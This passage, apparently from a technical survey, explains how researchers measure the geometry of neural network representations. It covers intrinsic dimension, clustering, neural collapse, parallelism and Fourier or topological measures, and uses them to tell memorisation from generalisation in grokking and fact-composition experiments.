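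The same formula gives a baseline for modular addition. Random embeddings of 113 numbers in 128 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 1/(1/113 + 1/128) = 60, while the ratio for numbers arranged on five circles of equal size is 10. The drop should be easy to detect. But the embeddings start at about 60 before training, so a high value early in training is not evidence that the network has stored the training pairs.

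A single high-variance direction can make the dimension appear to fall. Ten directions with equal variance have a participation ratio and an effective rank of 10. If the variance along one of them grows tenfold, the participation ratio drops to 3.3 and the effective rank to 5.7, although the other nine haven't changed. Recomputing both measures without that direction shows this, since the remaining nine still give 9. Failing to centre the data has a similar effect. In the uncentred embeddings of *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the mean direction dominated the spectrum.

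Noise usually has the opposite effect, and TwoNN is particularly vulnerable because it relies on the shortest distances in the dataset. Facco and colleagues took points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, the correct value, but it rose as they added more points, because neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. They suggest repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant.

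*Less is More* also tested the effect of noise, using embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. The mean local dimension was fairly stable at low noise levels but shifted by more than one at the highest. The estimate also depends on the sample and neighbourhood sizes, so the paper advises against comparing absolute values between architectures and looks at changes within a training run instead.

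### Dimension in runs that do and do not generalise

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 two-layer transformers on division modulo 97, varying the weight decay and the share of the data used for training. They used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations on held-out pairs. When a network grokked, the dimension dropped suddenly as held-out accuracy rose. The lowest dimension in each run averaged 8.53 for networks that grokked and 16.16 for those that still had low held-out accuracy after 40,000 steps.

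These averages mix two effects, because weight decay and training share also influence which networks grok. A network with strong weight decay might have a lower dimension whether or not it generalises. The timing of the drop is better evidence, since the settings don't change within a run. In runs with little training data and late grokking, however, the dimension first spiked as accuracy began to rise, then fell below its earlier plateau.

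*Less is More* measures local dimension using only training data. It trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197 with between 10% and 50% of the pairs, using five seeds for each share. Training accuracy was soon almost perfect in every case. Mean local dimension in the last layer rose during the first few thousand steps. In the runs that grokked, it then dropped significantly, starting at about the time held-out accuracy began to rise. In the runs with 10% and 15% of the data, which didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, it stayed mostly flat after the initial rise.

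Here geometry clearly separates two groups that training accuracy cannot. But the runs differ in how much data they had, and a flat curve could also come from a network that would have grokked later.

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern on held-out pairs with three primes. For addition modulo 197, mean local dimension reached about 20–25 during memorisation and fell to near 5 at grokking. They also found that a prominent loop emerged among the token embeddings as the network generalised. Local dimension can't detect such a loop, because a circle and an open curve both have a local dimension of 1.

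The effective rank of weight matrices has also fallen at grokking. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and tracked the singular values of each weight matrix. To compute effective rank, they divide the entropy by the matrix's rank instead of taking its exponential, so their values are not comparable with those above.

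With 30% of the data and strong weight decay, the rank of the weight matrices fell as the held-out loss dropped. Without weight decay, the same amount of data produced neither grokking nor low rank. With 90% of the data and no weight decay, the network generalised and had low-rank weights from early in training. Weight decay encourages low rank but does not fully explain it, because low rank accompanied generalisation even without weight decay. The exact timing is in dispute. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) finds that the rank of the embeddings continues to fall long after accuracy has risen.

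A low-rank weight matrix limits the number of directions in which its immediate output can vary, but a high-rank matrix can also produce low-dimensional activations if its inputs vary in only a few directions. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) reports that weight rank tends to fall with stronger weight decay, a higher learning rate or smaller batches. A comparison between runs should therefore hold all three constant.

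### The sign is not fixed

In all of these arithmetic experiments, lower dimension accompanied generalisation. The main objection to using dimension as a test is that this relationship can reverse. In image classifiers trained with permuted labels, falling manifold dimension accompanied memorisation. A manifold here is the set of representations belonging to one class, and its dimension describes the variation within that set.

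Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use a theory that helps to explain why. It defines the capacity of a representation as, roughly, the number of class clouds divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate them with a flat boundary, after assigning each cloud to one of two sides at random. Capacity is approximately

(1 + 1/*R*²) / *D*,

where *D* is the dimension of the clouds and *R* is their radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. If *R* is 1, reducing *D* from 10 to 5 raises capacity from 0.2 to 0.4, so 100 clouds need about 250 dimensions instead of 500. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the members of a class have anything in common. Flattening the clouds makes classes easier to separate even if the labels are arbitrary.

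With the four items, for example, a network trained to name the letter could place Ax and Ay at −1 and Bx and By at +1. If the labels are arbitrary and happen to pair Ax with By and Bx with Ay, the network could place those pairs at −1 and +1 instead. The two arrangements differ only in which items share a position. Both have dimension 1, and training rewards them equally.

A network can thus compress its activations by discarding details that don't matter to a general rule, or by forcing unrelated examples together because they share a label. It can also memorise without much compression by keeping its examples apart in many directions, which would explain the high dimension before grokking.

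The sign of the difference can also depend on which quantity is measured. When Yunis and colleagues trained a simple network on CIFAR10, the weights of its middle layers had a much higher rank with random labels than with true ones. This need not conflict with the permuted-label result, which concerns variation within a class rather than the rank of a weight matrix. They also caution that high-rank solutions might generalise too, and that nobody knows the minimum rank a given task requires.

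The relationship between dimension and held-out accuracy also depends on the layer. Among image classifiers that all fitted their training sets perfectly, Brown and colleagues found that those with higher held-out accuracy had a lower dimension in the last layer but a higher peak dimension, which occurred in the early layers. Their explanation is that a network has to extract varied features before it can discard the irrelevant ones. Very strong regularisation reduced both dimensions. Held-out accuracy then fell, even though last-layer dimension kept declining and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

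Those measurements used held-out images, so using held-out inputs instead of training inputs doesn't determine the sign either. Deliberately reducing the rank also doesn't guarantee an improvement. In a language model with 257 million weights, *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) reduced the mean effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17, and validation loss rose by 1.10%.

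## Measuring clustering

Swapping two corners of the square destroys the relation between the items but leaves the square's dimension unchanged. To detect such a change, a measure has to consider which items belong together. Clustering measures do this by comparing how close representations are within chosen groups with how close they are across groups. A group might contain number pairs with the same sum, questions that pass through the same intermediate person or, in a memorised graph, nodes on the same path. If a network stores each item under an arbitrary key, the members of a group should be no closer to each other than to items outside it.

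### The cosine gap

The *cosine gap* is the mean cosine similarity within groups minus the mean cosine similarity between groups. The four items form two groups, A (Ax and Ay) and B (Bx and By). In the lookup code all the vectors are at right angles, so both means are 0 and the gap is 0. On the square, Ax and Ay are at right angles, as are Bx and By, so the mean within groups is 0. Between groups, Ax is opposite By and Ay is opposite Bx, while the other two pairs are at right angles, so the mean is (−1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.5 and the gap is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

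The within-group mean has to leave out each item's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Including it would raise the lookup code's gap to 0.5, which is the correct gap for the square.

The largest possible gap is 2, which requires two tight clusters in opposite directions. The arbitrary labels of the previous section, which pair Ax with By and Bx with Ay, can reach this gap. If the network places the first pair at −1 and the second at +1, the gap is 2 when we group the points by those labels and −1 when we group them by letter. A high gap shows only that the representations follow the chosen grouping. The researcher has to know from the task whether that grouping is a relation or a list of arbitrary labels.

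On the square, the three ways to split the four items into two pairs give gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which average 0. The average over all regroupings of the same sizes is 0 for any set of vectors, so shuffling the group labels many times gives a baseline centred on 0.

### The distance ratio

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses distances instead of angles:

distance ratio = (mean squared distance between group centres) / (mean squared distance of items from their own centre).

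On the square, the centres of A and B are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the squared distance between them is 4. Each item is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, so the ratio is 4. In the lookup code, the corresponding squared distances are 1 and 0.5, so the ratio is 2.

| Representations and grouping | Cosine gap | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup code, by letter | 0 | 2 |
| Square, by letter | 0.5 | 4 |
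| Square with Ay and By swapped, by letter | −1 | 0 |
| Two tight opposite clusters, by cluster | 2 | Unbounded |

The lookup code scores above 0 because the centres of two small groups differ even when the grouping is arbitrary. With *n* orthogonal unit vectors in each group, the ratio is 2/(*n* − 1), or about 0.14 for 15 items per group and 0.29 for eight. The number of probe inputs per group must therefore stay the same at every checkpoint, and a ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same sample.

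### The radius and dimension of a class

The distance ratio counts scatter in every direction, but a classifier has trouble only with scatter that reaches the boundary between classes. The radius and dimension in the capacity formula above concentrate on that part. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, estimate them for each class as follows:

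1. Draw a random vector **t**, which stands for the influence of all the other classes on the position of the boundary.
2. Find the anchor point for that vector, a weighted average of the points in the class that hold the boundary in place.
3. Repeat this for many random vectors.
4. Take the root mean square distance of the anchor points from the class centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin. This is the radius.
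5. Project each **t** onto the direction of its anchor point, square the result and average. This is the dimension.

The last step works because **t** has an average squared length of 1 along any single direction. If the class is a line segment, its anchor points all lie along that line and the average is 1. If it is a ball in ten dimensions, the anchor point can vary with **t** in all ten, and the average is about 10.

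### Grouping the same activations twice

Stephenson and colleagues studied where in a network memorisation takes place. They permuted the labels of a fraction of the training images in CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, and trained image classifiers until the networks fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. They then grouped the representations of the mislabelled images in two ways, by assigned label and by true class. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" would go into the dog group in the first analysis and the cat group in the second.

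At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the mislabelled images clustered by their true classes, with much the same geometry as test images. Grouped by their training labels, they had a capacity close to the theoretical minimum. The networks gave many of these images their true labels, although they were being trained on the wrong ones. By the end of training, the groups based on training labels had shrunk in radius and dimension in the late layers and become easy to separate, while the true classes had become tangled. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by true class.

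This suggests that replacing the weights of a late layer could undo the damage. Stephenson and colleagues took a fully trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, and reset only its last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the three layers after it unchanged. Test accuracy recovered to more than 90% of its best level during training, so the useful features had evidently survived in the earlier layers.

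Stephenson and colleagues attribute the order of events to the fact that correctly labelled images of a class share features, so their effects on the weights add up, while the effects of randomly labelled images mostly cancel out near the start of training. The experiment also depends on keeping the permuted labels that match the true ones by chance, as they did. Otherwise, the label "dog" would be evidence that a picture does not show a dog.

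Pictures of cats resemble each other before any training, so early layers can group them easily. The symbols in modular addition do not, so there is less reason to expect memorisation to concentrate in the late layers for that task. In either case, the double grouping separates clusters that follow the training labels from clusters that follow the structure of the task.

### Clusters of an unspoken intermediate step

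In a classifier, inputs are grouped by the answer that training rewards. Chains of facts allow a more revealing grouping, because the network can cluster questions by an intermediate entity that it never has to output. For "the mother of the wife of *x*", each group contains all questions in which *x* has the same wife.

Ye and colleagues measured such clusters in an eight-layer network of the GPT-2 design, which they trained from scratch on the single facts described earlier and 273,600 two-step questions. We can call the facts that also occurred inside training questions linked, and those that occurred only alone isolated. Training went through three phases:

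- In Phase I, the network memorised the facts and the training questions but answered almost no new questions.
- In Phase II, it learned to answer new combinations of two linked facts.
- In Phase III, which took much longer, it learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the first step and a linked fact in the second.

It never learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the second step.

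Ye and colleagues computed two scores for each intermediate entity from the layer 5 vector at the first relation, *r*₁. The cohesion score is the mean cosine similarity between the vectors that reach the entity through linked facts and their centre. The alignment score compares that same centre with the vectors that reach the entity through isolated facts. Cohesion rose along with accuracy on new combinations of linked facts. Alignment rose later, along with accuracy on questions that began with an isolated fact.

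The levels of the two scores are not directly comparable. An average of 19 linked facts lead to each entity. If their vectors were all at right angles, each would still have a cosine similarity of 1/√19 = 0.23 with a centre that includes it, whereas an isolated vector would score 0. Neither score compares different entities, so both would also rise if all the vectors in the layer drifted in a common direction. A cosine gap would remove that effect. The different timing of the two curves is harder to explain by drift, because the drift would have to affect linked facts first.

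### Readable before it is usable

An alternative to measuring clustering is to check whether the intermediate entity can be read from the vector. Ye and colleagues did this in two ways. One applies the network's own output weights directly to the layer-5 vector and takes the highest-scoring token. The other first inserts the vector into a random question and lets the remaining layers process it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method recovered the right entity.

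| Source and method | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts, read directly | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Isolated facts, read directly | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| Linked facts, after the remaining layers | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Isolated facts, after the remaining layers | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

The entity was already readable in 92.1% of cases in Phase I, before the network could use it to answer new questions, because training on single facts rewards the network for producing the entity at this position. The entity can be readable even if its vectors don't form a cluster. For example, a readout that uses only the first coordinate gives the same result for (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), although their cosine similarity is 0.1. The next step of the computation may depend on the other coordinates, in which case what is learned from one vector won't carry over to the other.

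Ye and colleagues also argue that linked and isolated facts were equally readable in Phase II, although the network could reason only with the linked ones. The second method supports this (99.9% against 98.6%), but direct reading shows a clear difference (98.8% against 81.3%).

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They removed standalone statements of the linked facts from the training set but kept the two-step questions that depended on them. At first the network could state some of these facts, which suggests that it represented the intermediate entities in a readable form. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-step questions continued to rise. A network can therefore use entities that aren't readable, as well as have readable ones that it doesn't use.

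Patching, which inserts one question's vector into another, directly tests whether the network uses the vector. It worked for linked facts in Phases II and III and for isolated facts in Phase III, but almost never in Phase I. The Phase I failures are ambiguous because patching would fail even with perfectly clustered vectors if the network had not yet learned to apply the second relation to an entity in the middle layers.

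### Necessary but not sufficient

The same two requirements explain why Ye and colleagues call clustering necessary but not sufficient. The network must represent the intermediate entity consistently and also learn to get from that representation to the answer. In the eight-layer network, both developed at the same time, so cohesion and accuracy rose together. With three-step questions, and in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy was still rising slowly.

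Phase III offers a comparison because the network can already apply the second relation, which meets the second requirement. It only has to bring the isolated facts' vectors into the existing clusters. Alignment should therefore follow accuracy closely, and it did in both networks. In the larger one, accuracy fluctuated widely and alignment fluctuated with it.

The left-to-right rule gives even clearer evidence that clusters are not sufficient for a correct answer. Under that rule, a linked first step produces the same cluster whether the second fact is linked or isolated, but the network answers correctly only when the second fact is linked.

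The evidence that clusters are necessary is weaker. Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of linked facts and found that alignment and accuracy both rose at 80% but stayed low at 50% and 30%. But changing the data may affect accuracy in other ways. A direct test would prevent the clusters from forming without changing the data.

### A clustering alarm for grokking

If clusters form before a network generalises, they could be used to predict generalisation. Golwala tested this on small transformers, most of them trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. Every 100 steps, the method computes the distance ratio for up to 1,500 held-out pairs, grouped by correct answer, using the vector just before the final readout. It predicts generalisation when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala dates grokking to the first measurement at which held-out accuracy exceeds 95%.

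For modular multiplication, the flag came before grokking in all eight seeds, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The weight norm fell below Golwala's threshold an average of 450 steps after grokking, a lag that Truong compares with the late compression of the representations. In single runs on other tasks, the flag came 400 steps before grokking for addition and 2,900 steps before for division. The longest lead was 14,800 steps, for combining permutations of five objects, but in that run the weight norm also gave a warning 12,600 steps before grokking.

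The lead depends heavily on the definition of grokking. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded held-out accuracy 200 steps after the flag. It was between 31% and 37% in three runs, 7.1% in one and 99.3% in the other. Guessing would give about 1%, so accuracy was already rising at or soon after the flag in every run. The ratio gives advance notice that accuracy will pass 95%, but these results don't establish that the clusters form before accuracy begins to rise.

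The lead disappeared with more training data. It was zero with 50% of the pairs, and with 40% the flag came 500 steps late. Golwala takes this to mean that the geometry and the behaviour change almost together when data is plentiful. A simpler explanation is that the flag needs a baseline from step 3,000 and so can't appear before step 3,100, by which time both networks had generalised (at step 3,100 with 50% of the pairs and step 3,000 with 40%).

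Golwala also changed the training settings when the flag appeared. Cutting weight decay to a tenth of its value delayed grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average, while raising weight decay or the learning rate brought grokking forward by several hundred steps. This does not show that the clusters cause generalisation, because the experiment didn't make the same changes at other times, and weight decay may matter just as much before the flag.

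Golwala says memorisation cannot inflate the ratio because it uses only held-out pairs. But the random split can hold out a pair while leaving the same pair in reverse order in the training set. For addition and multiplication, a network that ignored the order of its inputs would therefore place about 30% of the held-out pairs in the right cluster by memory alone.

### Tight clusters from random labels

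The main objection to clustering as a sign of relational structure comes from image classifiers trained for a long time. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho found that when training continues after a classifier reaches zero training error, the last-layer representations of each class shrink towards a single point. They call this neural collapse. The class centres also spread out until they are equally far apart. For *K* classes, the cosine similarity between any two centres, measured from their common mean, is −1/(*K* − 1). This makes the cosine gap *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 2 for two classes, 1.11 for ten and 1.01 for 97. The two tight clusters with a gap of 2 are those of a fully collapsed two-class network.

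*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens. It treats the last-layer representations as free variables, as if the rest of the network could place each training example anywhere, and proves that, with weight decay, equally large classes and at least as many dimensions as classes, every arrangement with the lowest possible loss is fully collapsed. The proof doesn't depend on what the examples look like, so a cat and a lorry with the same label end up at the same point. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues report that collapse persists when they train large networks on random labels.

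The match may not be perfect in practice. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that memorising noisy labels loosens the clusters. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) finds that training examples have larger margins with natural labels than with random ones, where the margin is roughly how decisively the network prefers the right class. The margins also varied widely after 200 epochs, whereas full collapse would make them all equal. Random labels may therefore produce looser clusters. But tightness also depends on training length and network size, so no fixed threshold would identify memorisation.

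The choice of formula also affects which codes can be told apart. Zhu and colleagues measure collapse by comparing the scatter within classes with the spread of the class centres in each direction, ignoring directions in which the centres don't differ. In the four-item example, grouped by letter, this measure is 0 for both the square and the lookup code, which normally indicates complete collapse. It is 0 because Ax and Ay differ only at right angles to the line between the two centres, as do Bx and By. The cosine gap and the distance ratio do differ between the two codes.

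### Which held-out measurement to use

Training examples can therefore form clusters even when a network has only memorised them. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the clusters of training and test images separately. They divided the scatter within classes by the spread of the class centres, so a lower value means tighter clusters. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR10, this value approached 0 on the training images but not on the test images. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test clusters became tighter and the training clusters looser, so the network that generalised best had the loosest training clusters. Hui and colleagues add that they compared the networks after a finite training time, and that they would expect all the training clusters to collapse eventually.

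They also distinguish two forms of collapse on new inputs. In the weak form, every new input lands on one of the class points. In the strong form, it lands on the point for its correct class. A network could meet the weak condition while assigning new inputs to classes at random, so tight clusters among held-out inputs do not guarantee good test performance, whereas strong collapse would. Full strong collapse is unrealistic, because it would have to occur even with ten training examples, but it is easy to measure how close new inputs come to the correct class points.

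Measuring clustering on held-out inputs answers the random-label objection. Each group's centre is the mean of its training inputs' activations. A held-out input's score is its cosine similarity with the centre of its correct group, minus its mean similarity with the other centres. If the x items are the training inputs and the y items are held out, the lookup code scores 0 and the square scores 1. A network can form arbitrarily tight clusters of training examples with random labels, but no rule connects those labels to new inputs, so the held-out score stays at 0 on average. The earlier precautions about mirror images and shuffled relations also apply.

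How much clustering reveals also depends on the layer. Just before the output, held-out clusters based on the correct answer give little information beyond held-out accuracy. Hui and colleagues make a similar point about their test images, arguing that widely scattered representations would produce erratic decisions, so any network with fewer test errors should have less scatter. Clusters based on an intermediate entity in a middle layer, like those of Ye and colleagues, give more independent information. Measuring a layer or two before the last may not be enough, since a preliminary experiment by Hui and colleagues on handwritten digits found some collapse in earlier layers too.

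Very tight clusters can also remove structure that a network needs for other tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from vehicles, then trained it further to identify the specific kind of animal or vehicle. Checkpoints with tighter training clusters had lower accuracy on the second task. In the four-item example, suppose a network places Ax and Ay at one point and Bx and By at the opposite point. Its cosine gap by letter is a perfect 2, even on held-out items, but it no longer represents the context. The square has a gap of only 0.5 but represents both the letter and the context.

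## Measuring linear and relational structure

The square in the four-item example has a modest cosine gap, but it is the easier code to reuse because changing A to B produces the same shift in both contexts. Bernardi and colleagues used two measures that test directly for this consistency.

### Parallel shifts

The *parallelism score* is the cosine between the vectors that encode the same change in different contexts. The two shifts from A to B are identical on the square, which gives a score of 1, and at right angles in the lookup code, which gives 0. With more than two contexts, we average the cosine over all pairs of shifts. Centring doesn't change the score, because subtraction cancels any shared offset.

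The calculation requires deciding which items to pair. If the contexts are known, Ax goes with Bx and Ay with By. Bernardi and colleagues instead try every way of pairing the two groups and report the highest score. This gives the same result for the four items, but in noisy data the highest of many scores tends to be too high, so it needs to be compared with a baseline.

### A classifier in a new context

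*Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained in some contexts and tested in others. For example, the readout fitted on the x items has an accuracy on the y items of 100% for the square and an expected 50%, which is chance, for the lookup code.

| Code, grouped by letter | Parallelism score | Accuracy in the other context |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup code | 0 | 50% (chance) |
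| Square | 1 | 100% |
| Square with Ay and By swapped | −1 | 0% |
| Square with By raised by 1 in a third dimension | 0.89 | 100% |
| Two tight clusters, one for each letter | 1 | 100% |

A square with a raised corner is an example of the distorted square mentioned earlier, which allows every grouping and still generalises. The distortion changes the parallelism score, but it doesn't affect the accuracy until a point crosses the boundary.

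Neither measure distinguishes the square from the tight clusters, which retain no information about the context. Scoring the same points by context as well as by letter would show the difference.

The result also depends on which items we train on. Bernardi and colleagues average over all possible choices. With four items, one choice is to train on only Ax and By, which puts the boundary through Ay and Bx. Two of the four splits have this problem, so the square's average falls to 75%, while the tight clusters stay at 100%. Larger designs avoid this problem. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, use eight conditions, train on three of the four in each group and test on the remaining two. If the conditions sit at the corners of a cube, all 16 such splits give 100%. As a baseline, they shuffle the coordinates separately within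 each condition, which keeps the values but destroys any shared direction.

### Readable but not reusable

An ordinary classifier trains on examples from every context, so it can succeed on a lookup code. Bernardi and colleagues compared ordinary classification with cross-condition generalisation on recordings from monkeys. The monkeys' task had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary classifiers could read most of these groupings from the neurons, but very few groupings generalised across conditions. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, an ordinary classifier identified the context with about 90% accuracy, while cross-condition generalisation was at chance.

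Bernardi and colleagues also report that cross-condition generalisation for context was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, whereas ordinary accuracy did not change significantly. This contrast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in two of the three brain areas the two measures fell by nearly the same estimated amount (0.069 and 0.063 in one, 0.065 and 0.053 in the other), and the estimates for ordinary accuracy were much noisier.

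Zeng and Wang applied the measures to language models, using a task in which lookup and relational solutions lead to different behaviour. The model has to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words, and occasionally a hidden change of context reverses all the correct answers. A model that tracks the context can reverse its other answers after a single mistake, while one that stores each word with its answer has to relearn them one at a time.

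Across sessions with 11 open models, the parallelism score for context averaged 0.50 when the model reversed its answers at once and 0.41 when it didn't. Cross-condition generalisation was 85% in the first group and 75% in the second. Both differences are in the expected direction, but ordinary accuracy was also higher in the first group, at 86% against 79%, so the context was easier to read in general. Larger models reversed their answers more often and also tended to have stronger context geometry, so some of the gap may reflect model size. The averages are also too close to classify a single session with a score of 0.45. Zeng and Wang's attempt to train models towards parallel codes, described later, is a better test of whether the geometry matters.

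A more basic problem is that training labels can produce high scores on both measures. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as greater than 4 or not. In the last hidden layer, an ordinary classifier could read all 35 groupings of the digits, but only the two the network was trained on scored significantly above chance on both measures. They had chosen those two arbitrarily, and the images had no structure that favoured them. A meaningless grouping would presumably have scored just as well, just as networks form tight clusters from random labels.

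The test conditions are new to the classifier, but the network has trained on all of them. High cross-condition generalisation therefore shows that a code is reusable, without showing that the network can extend it to conditions it has not trained on. Testing that requires also excluding the test conditions from the network's training.

### Parallelograms among embeddings

Modular addition has no separate contexts to compare, but the same idea applies to the numbers themselves. Liu and colleagues count parallelograms such as the earlier E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. The equation can also be written E₆ − E₅ = E₉ − E₈, so adding 1 to 5 produces the same shift as adding 1 to 8. The two shifts in a parallelogram are thus parallel and equal in length.

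Liu and colleagues define the measure for ordinary addition, without the wrap-around:

1. List every two sums that have the same total, such as 5 + 9 and 6 + 8.
2. Add the embeddings for each sum and compute the distance between the two results.
3. Count the cases in which the distance is below a small threshold, and divide by the length of the list.

Numbers evenly spaced along a line score 1, and random embeddings almost always score 0.

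Training on some sums can create parallelograms that cover others. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, which both make 4, and 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, which both make 6. Suppose also that the decoder never gives the same answer to two different vectors. To answer correctly, the network must then arrange its embeddings so that

E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃ and E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄.

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. The network has not been trained on 0 + 5 or 2 + 3, but it now represents them by the same vector, so one training example of 0 + 5 would be enough for it to learn the answer to both.

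Liu and colleagues continue the example until the numbers from 0 to 5 have to lie evenly spaced on a line. Seven of the 21 possible sums are enough. (They say eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice.) Even then, the decoder needs at least one example of each total, because the line doesn't determine which answer goes with which position.

The assumption about the decoder rules out lookup. Without it, a flexible decoder could learn to give the same answer to two unrelated vectors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks memorised when the decoder learned fast and the embeddings changed slowly.

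Liu and colleagues also use the parallelograms to predict accuracy directly. They treat a sum as answerable if it is in the training set or forms a parallelogram with one that is. For the numbers 0 to 9, the share of answerable sums agreed well with the network's measured accuracy. Few geometric measures allow such a specific prediction, but the conditions were favourable because each embedding was a single number and the network had addition built in.

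Liu and colleagues don't expect the agreement to carry over easily to larger embeddings. If the numbers are evenly spaced along the first coordinate and arbitrary in all the others, the count is close to 0, even though a decoder that reads only the first coordinate would generalise perfectly. A low count is therefore evidence of lookup only if the researcher has first removed the directions the decoder ignores.

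### Why circles need a different measure

Parallelogram counts also fail on the circles that networks learn for modular addition. On a twelve-hour clock of radius 1, the embeddings of 1 and 5 add up to a vector of length 1 that points to 3 o'clock. The embeddings of 2 and 4 add up to a vector that points the same way but has length 1.73. Both pairs total 6, but their vector sums differ, so the four embeddings don't form a parallelogram. 7 + 11 also equals 6 modulo 12, but its vector sum points the opposite way, to 9 o'clock. Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a decoder may treat all the points in one "pizza slice" of the plane as equivalent.

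The parallelism score has a similar weakness. On a circle, adding 1 turns each vector by a fixed angle, so the shift from 1 to 2 points in a different direction from the shift from 4 to 5. The *p* shifts lead back to the start, so they add up to zero. Since they are equally long, their average cosine is −1/(*p* − 1), or about −0.009 for *p* = 113. The same argument applies to the orthogonal vectors of the lookup code, so it has the same score as the circle.

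The circle still fits the definition of relational structure, since adding 1 is the same rotation everywhere, instead of the same shift. A researcher could detect this by fitting a linear map from each number to the next on some numbers, then testing it on others. The rotation would also work for the new numbers, while a map fitted to orthogonal vectors would contain no information about them.

### Fourier concentration

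A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into regular waves and measures the strength of each, detects the circles more directly. Suppose we list the embeddings in order from 0 to *p* − 1 and follow one coordinate along the list. If the embeddings go around a circle *k* times, the coordinate rises and falls in a wave with *k* cycles. To find the share of each frequency *k*, we square its strength in each coordinate, add the squares, and divide by the total over all frequencies.

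For *p* = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies. Random embeddings spread their variance evenly, with just under 2% at each frequency, so the five strongest would have about a tenth of the total. In the trained network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, only six frequencies had non-negligible strength in the embeddings, and the later layers made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

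The embeddings give the network the sine and cosine of each number's angle. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the attention and MLP layers combine them using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

and the corresponding one for the sine. The output layer then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single frequency the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, which leaves very little margin. Adding up the scores for five frequencies widens the margin, because an answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another.

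Nanda and colleagues confirmed that these frequencies mattered by removing them, which reduced the network's performance to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. A measure based on the embeddings alone can include structure that the network hardly uses, such as the sixth frequency here.

The transform requires the researcher to know the right order for the list. For multiplication modulo 7, for instance, the order around the circle is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Each number is three times the one before it, modulo 7, and multiplying 5 by 3 gives 1 again. A network might place the numbers on a perfect circle in that order, but a transform over 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would spread the circle's strength over several frequencies.

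Later studies have relied less on a full account of the network. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* examines the distribution of the embedding values, which requires neither an order nor a frequency. The values start out in a bell curve and develop two peaks as the network learns. A wave would produce two peaks because its values are concentrated near its highest and lowest points, but other structures could produce them too. The interpretation of circular embeddings has also changed. They don't identify the computation on their own, because networks can combine them using more than one algorithm, as a later section explains.

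### Detecting loops

*Persistent homology* finds holes and loops in a set of points without using labels. We pick a distance, link every pair of points closer than that, and fill in every triangle whose three corners are all linked. As we increase the distance, loops appear and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it survives. Loops due to chance usually have low persistence, while points arranged in a ring produce a loop with high persistence. Chung and Abbott describe how neuroscientists used the method to find a ring in the activity of the neurons that track which way an animal's head is pointing.

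On the square, the sides have length 2 and the diagonals 2.83. A loop appears at a distance of 2, when the sides link up, and disappears at 2.83, when the diagonals complete the triangles, so its persistence is 0.83. In the lookup code all the distances are 1.41, so every link and triangle appears at once and no loop forms. Swapping Ay and By doesn't change the square's loop, so the method detects the shape but not whether each item is in the right place.

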